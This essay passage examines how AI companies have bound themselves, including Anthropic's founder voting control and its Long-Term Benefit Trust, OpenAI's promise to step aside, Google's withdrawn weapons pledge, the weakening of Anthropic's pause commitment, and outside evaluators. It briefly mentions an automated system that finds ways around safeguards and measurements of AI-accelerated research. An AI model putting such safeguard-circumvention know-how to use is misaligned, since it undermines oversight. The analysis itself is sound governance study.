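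Class A and N shareholders have nearly all the money at stake but almost no power. Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, according to the filing quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote on those shares, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Both still have some influence through their contracts to supply and finance computing.

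The founders' own stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg says that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and would own about 2% after honouring their pledges to give away four fifths of their stake. They will keep 50.1% of the general vote either way, even if the company issues more shares.

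Investors also lost a seat on the board under the new structure. In 2023 Anthropic had created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, so that the board would represent them "into the future". A writer using the name loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that preferred shareholders still filled one seat under the charter in force in early October 2026. Since the listing, a general shareholder vote has filled every seat that the trust does not fill, and the founders hold a majority of that vote.

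The founders were restricting other shareholders, but with their consent. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' share. New buyers could read the terms before paying. The first shareholders cannot complain, as Jefferson's generation could, that the dead imposed the arrangement on them.

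Anthropic's filing justifies founder control by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Without founder control, shareholders who wanted faster growth could replace managers who held back a dangerous model. Founder control is also common. Of 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies are in a better position to demand control, so the figures don't show that control made the companies do well.

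Neither argument explains what would restrain the founders if they were the ones in a hurry. Anthropic's answer to that is the trust.

### The trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

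Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argues that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people harmed by its products usually cannot. It says that AI might do enormous harm to such people, and that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. The trust was meant to give Anthropic's leaders a reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first.

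Those leaders were the founders. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. If he wanted to release a model that the trust's four directors thought too dangerous, they could outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss him. The founders helped make a rule that restricts them, and the company's stated reasons for it describe temptations they would face. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, traces the plan to the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The lawyers who drafted it were describing their own clients, so their account is not independent. Still, there is better evidence that the founders meant to bind themselves than Elster found for most framers.

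The trust also restricts investors, who would normally elect the whole board. Holmes's argument about creditors may apply too, because a company that visibly restrains itself can win the confidence of customers and governments. The company would still be binding itself even if it did so for that benefit.

It is less certain how much the trust restrains the founders in practice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they must act through the directors they choose. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

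The trust's right to choose a majority of the board also depends on its filling its seats. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four, as loops noted, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so while the seat was empty Amodei could decide an ordinary vote that split evenly.

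Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board chose the first five, which might protect the mission or compromise the trustees' independence. Four of the five have since left, including Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The founders therefore have less direct influence over who serves than they once did, although the trustees must notify a committee of the board before appointing anyone.

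### Who can overrule the trust

A rule does not bind its makers for long if they can repeal it at will. Anthropic recognized this problem in 2023. It wanted to prevent people from getting around the trust when the stakes were high, but it also called the trust an experiment and thought that few such designs are right the first time. It expected the trustees and either the board or the shareholders to agree on most amendments. But it added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained power.

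An online critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection was reasonable, since outsiders could not see how large the required majorities were. In October 2026 the trust agreement was still not public, and loops urged Anthropic to publish it. The charter gave shareholders no way to bypass the trustees. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders, so loops inferred that any way to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement.

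Fried defended the failsafe to Gioino in June 2026. He expected trustees who could lose their positions to back off from anything investors would find intolerable, which would let them push the company in a certain direction without repeating what happened at Ben & Jerry's. He added that nobody had yet tested the failsafe.

The listing has changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Class A holders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win such a vote without the founders' share. Fried assumed that investors would keep the trustees from going too far. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trustees now have to worry about the founders and employees, who include the people the trust was meant to restrain.

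This would give legal form to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when a founder and the staff together defeated the board. The trust would still constrain the founders, though not strictly bind them. They would have to persuade their employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and do so openly enough to embarrass a company that advertises its restraint. The constraint is strongest when employees side with the trustees. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties must agree.

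### Colleagues and successors

The seven founders have also bound themselves to one another, because each has accepted that the others may outvote him or her. A majority of them decides how the company that holds the founders' share will vote, and all 50.1% goes that way. If four founders favour a proposal and three oppose it, the four win even if every Class A share other than their own goes against them. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share follows the public vote. If the Class A shares split 60 to 40, for example, the founders' share splits in the same proportion, so the Class A majority decides the result.

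Ben Mann has been with Anthropic since it began in January 2021 and, according to the filing, is often called a co-founder. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that he does not belong to the founders' company and will not help decide its vote. Anthropic said that his role had not changed. Other employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote only on limited matters, possibly including whether to overrule the trust.

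Founder control ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Four could leave without ending it, and two of the remaining three, as a majority, could then direct 50.1% of the vote. Dina adds that the founders may name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If those successors count towards the three, control could pass to people unknown to shareholders and outlast all seven founders. Otherwise, the founders' share will expire within a working lifetime.

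The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Later chief executives would answer to a board mostly chosen by the trust and would have no controlling share with which to resist it. The founders have thus bound their successors more tightly than themselves, much as the French deputies of 1791 did with their rules for amending the constitution.

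The founders may have good reasons for this. A founder may trust his own judgment and that of six colleagues he has known for years, but not that of a chief executive whom nobody has yet chosen. Ulysses also trusted his present judgment more than the judgment he would have when he heard the Sirens, but in his case both belonged to the same person. Fried argues that anyone designing such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial", among the guardians as well as the managers. The trustees choose their own replacements, so future trustees might also lose interest in the purpose for which the founders created the trust.

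Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board briefly made chief executive in his place, both left OpenAI to start their own AI companies. Neither gave an outside body the power to overrule investors.

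## What AI founders have promised about their own conduct, and what became of it

A company's charter and share classes give people rights that a court can enforce. AI companies have also publicly promised to stop, wait or stay out of certain work, but most of these promises create no such rights. They would mainly burden the companies that made them, so they look more like self-binding than most of what framers put into constitutions, but the companies can also take them back much more easily.

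### OpenAI's offer to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

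The purpose fits Elster's account well, since OpenAI foresaw a temptation and promised in advance to resist it. But it created no outside means of enforcing the promise. Its own leaders would decide whether a rival was close, ahead of them and careful enough, and people who run a company seldom conclude all three things about a competitor. The charter gave no rival a right to demand help and included no procedure for amending it. Competition law might also have been an obstacle, since regulators tend to be suspicious when one large company agrees to stop competing with another.

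OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It may have come closest in November 2023, when, as Reuters reported, the directors who had just fired Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, but Dario Amodei turned them down. It is unclear whether the directors had the charter in mind.

Earlier that year, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman had cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles which, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, contain no promise to step aside for anyone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that the emphasis has shifted towards economic benefits. OpenAI has also reworded its mission statement six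 times in nine years, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and it dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Yet the old charter was still on its website in June 2026, so OpenAI has neither clearly kept nor clearly withdrawn the promise.

The people who would lose out if OpenAI kept its promise to step aside have changed too. In 2018 it had no investors, and its staff and donors would have given up mostly the prestige of being first. Stepping aside today would cost shareholders a great deal of money, and all of them invested after the charter appeared.

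### Google and weapons

Google's promise about weapons did cost the company business while it lasted. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles saying that Google would not build, among other things, weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. He added that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. Google did not renew the Maven contract. In October it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

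On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but those principles allow many kinds of weapons.

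Pichai ran Google both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so this wasn't a new leader dropping a predecessor's rule. The promise was also partly an exchange with employees who objected to military work. They got a commitment in return for staying and calming down, but no power to stop Google from withdrawing it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly tried to bind it with a similar bargain, making the sale conditional on keeping their technology out of military use. Eleven years later, Hassabis defended Google's removal of a similar limit.

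### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most detailed promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied the development of stronger models to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

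Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. These are the changes that bear most on its own freedom of action:

| Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the commitment to pause; allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing; turned one automatic trigger for stricter safeguards into an occasion for more tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
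| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the commitment to pause whatever rivals do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Made clear that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
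| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research; promised to disclose when it redacts public risk reports |

Some early changes followed failures to comply. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its revision notes (Anthropic, 2026) to a few lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It judged the danger minimal and lengthened the interval between tests. That may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be unreliable, but it is also how a promise weakens when the people who must keep it also write it. Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

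Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company commits itself to delay only for models it considers "highly capable", and only in certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The table compares the two policies for a highly capable model that does not yet have adequate safeguards:

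| Situation | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival is close and lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic first revises the policy | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which of these applies | Pause | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

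A close rival with weak safeguards is probably the most likely of these situations in a race, and it is the one in which Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations alone.

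The new policy also requires both the board and the trust to approve Anthropic's risk report if the company goes ahead mainly because other developers' models make the extra risk from its own relatively small. In other cases the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. The trustees can therefore refuse approval in a case where the company has made no promise to wait. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets the board change the policy after consulting the trust, without its approval, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The trust's power to elect most of the board gives it some protection against such changes.

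Much also depends on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if automated research has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, which makes progress ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other things slow it down. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

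### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it follows human intentions and values). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

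Anthropic thus held back even though it had dropped its promise to do so nine months earlier, which counts against the suspicion that it dropped the promise to avoid ever having to slow down. But the voluntary delay was not self-binding, because Amodei did what he thought right at the time and could have ended the delay the next morning. The delay also didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7% at the opening.

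Two other measures come closer to precommitment. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, mostly from teams that build its models. It could move them back, but that would take time. It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This is a delay in Elster's sense, though Anthropic decides which models it covers. Amodei wants a law to impose a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

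In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made another promise in passing. He thinks AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Elster would have called this a decision to decide. Nobody else can check what Amodei believes, and he would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely while running a company whose value depends on the conclusion that it can.

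### Can a promise bind someone who may rewrite it?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, alluded to Ulysses when he said he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the company had never really bound itself, because it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

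One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a promise to revise the policy in light of experience is very different from a promise that depends on what rivals do. The reader argued that Anthropic could have written the second kind of promise from the start if it had meant that, and thought it had clearly presented the original policy as unconditional. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund likewise describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

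George Mason opposed a ban on paper money because nobody can foresee every emergency, and the same reasoning is part of the case for letting AI companies revise their promises. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would matter or what the safeguards would cost. A company that had made its first policy impossible to change would now be running tests that its own researchers consider poor.

A rival's decision to carry on is not in itself a reason for Anthropic to do the same. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's model carries an independent risk of 3%. If both go ahead, the total risk is about 4%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. Anthropic's argument about rivals therefore works only if its pause would increase the risk elsewhere by more than the one percentage point it removes, for instance because the rival would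 face less pressure to be careful or because safety research would suffer. That could well be true, but it is a prediction by a company that stands to profit from going ahead.

Competition was also the most predictable pressure on the original promise. When Anthropic explained its trust in 2023, it named the temptation to put speed to market first. A wish to keep up with rivals could therefore be the lapse the promise was meant to prevent, or a sound judgment that pausing alone would do harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is like Waldron's drinker, who wants his keys back, or his believer, who has thought again. Anthropic's board had only the company's own account of why the facts had changed, whereas Ulysses' sailors had Circe's warning to go by.

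The old promise still constrained Anthropic by making a retreat embarrassing. Like Elster's smoker who tells his friends he is quitting, the company had exposed itself to sarcastic remarks, and it received them in February 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to break them openly than silently. Anthropic also says the old policy forced it to get difficult safety work done, although the company never announced a pause under that policy.

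Version 3.0 relies on similar pressure. It requires Anthropic to publish goals for its safety work, which are "not hard commitments", and to grade its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards. Goals that a company expects to reach help it organise work, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if safety and speed conflicted.

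Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly and still been free to revise its policy as it learned. For example, it could have made every loosening of the policy wait six months or require the trust's consent, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. Like the Polish override rule that Elster called essentially fictitious, the pause promise was weak because it was too easy to change.

### Giving away the money and keeping the vote

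Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge covers their own wealth, not the company's conduct. They can fulfill the pledge without losing control of the company, because their controlling vote does not depend on the shares they would give away.

The pledge could still affect how they run the company. Founders who will keep only a fifth of their gains have less of a personal stake in the result, like the French deputies who barred themselves from the next legislature. But the other four fifths would go to causes they care about. A founder who hopes to fund medical research with his shares still wants the price to rise, perhaps more than one who already has enough money for himself.

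As a public declaration, the pledge is probably not legally enforceable. American courts generally enforce a promise to a charity only if the charity gave something in return or acted in reliance on it, though a few states, such as Iowa, enforce such promises more readily. In 1989 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue because the synagogue had done neither. A general promise to give to charity is even harder to enforce, since no particular charity has a claim. The Giving Pledge, through which many billionaires promise to give away most of their fortunes, describes itself as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

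A founder who has promised to give away his shares can make the promise binding by signing an agreement with a named foundation or, more simply, by handing the shares over. Once a charity owns them, he cannot take them back. Until then, he can delay the gift unless he has agreed to a date.

### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive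 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The arrangement works like the one at the Denver clinic that held its patients' letters of confession. The company can still act badly, but it has more to lose if it does, because someone else can tell the public.

Anthropic soon used its power to redact. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Still, Anthropic controlled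 how much of the evidence readers could see in an assessment of itself.

Even so, readers learned things that Anthropic had not told them. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. In August Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version of the same report and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

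Such measurements matter because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and a doubled rate of progress is part of that definition. If the company alone did the measuring, it could avoid the promise without changing its wording. METR can make a measurement that suits Anthropic harder to defend, though it cannot force the company to delay.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information but can only ask for a delay in publication, though an assessor that hopes to return next year may find it hard to refuse.

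These arrangements were partly collective, because Anthropic and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Each company that lets evaluators in can point to others that have promised to do the same, which makes the concession easier to make, though nobody can sue a company that stops.

### Asking for a law

A company that cannot trust its rivals to stop can ask the state to restrict them all. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed it. The law requires large developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic argued that without such a law, companies would have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

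This was a modest form of self-binding. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required little new of it, but Anthropic could no longer stop publishing one if it fell behind. Companies with weaker practices had more to change. Like the Democrats who passed the tariff law of 1934, Anthropic gave up some of its own freedom in a way that also restricted its rivals. The rivals did not have to agree, so this was not an exchange like Shapiro's contract. It also does not look like an attempt to keep out small competitors, since the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

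Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic also handles its duties under laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy can contain promises that the law does not cover.

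Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would bind companies more tightly. He wants federal law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed at which companies use AI to build more powerful AI. He would let states go further in most areas. Some of this would again be easier for Anthropic than for its rivals, because Anthropic has already started doing it. But the speed limit would restrict Anthropic too. Its critics accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself, and on the day of its stock market debut more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on the practice. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has agreed to try. It would also apply when a careless rival was close behind, whereas Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation.
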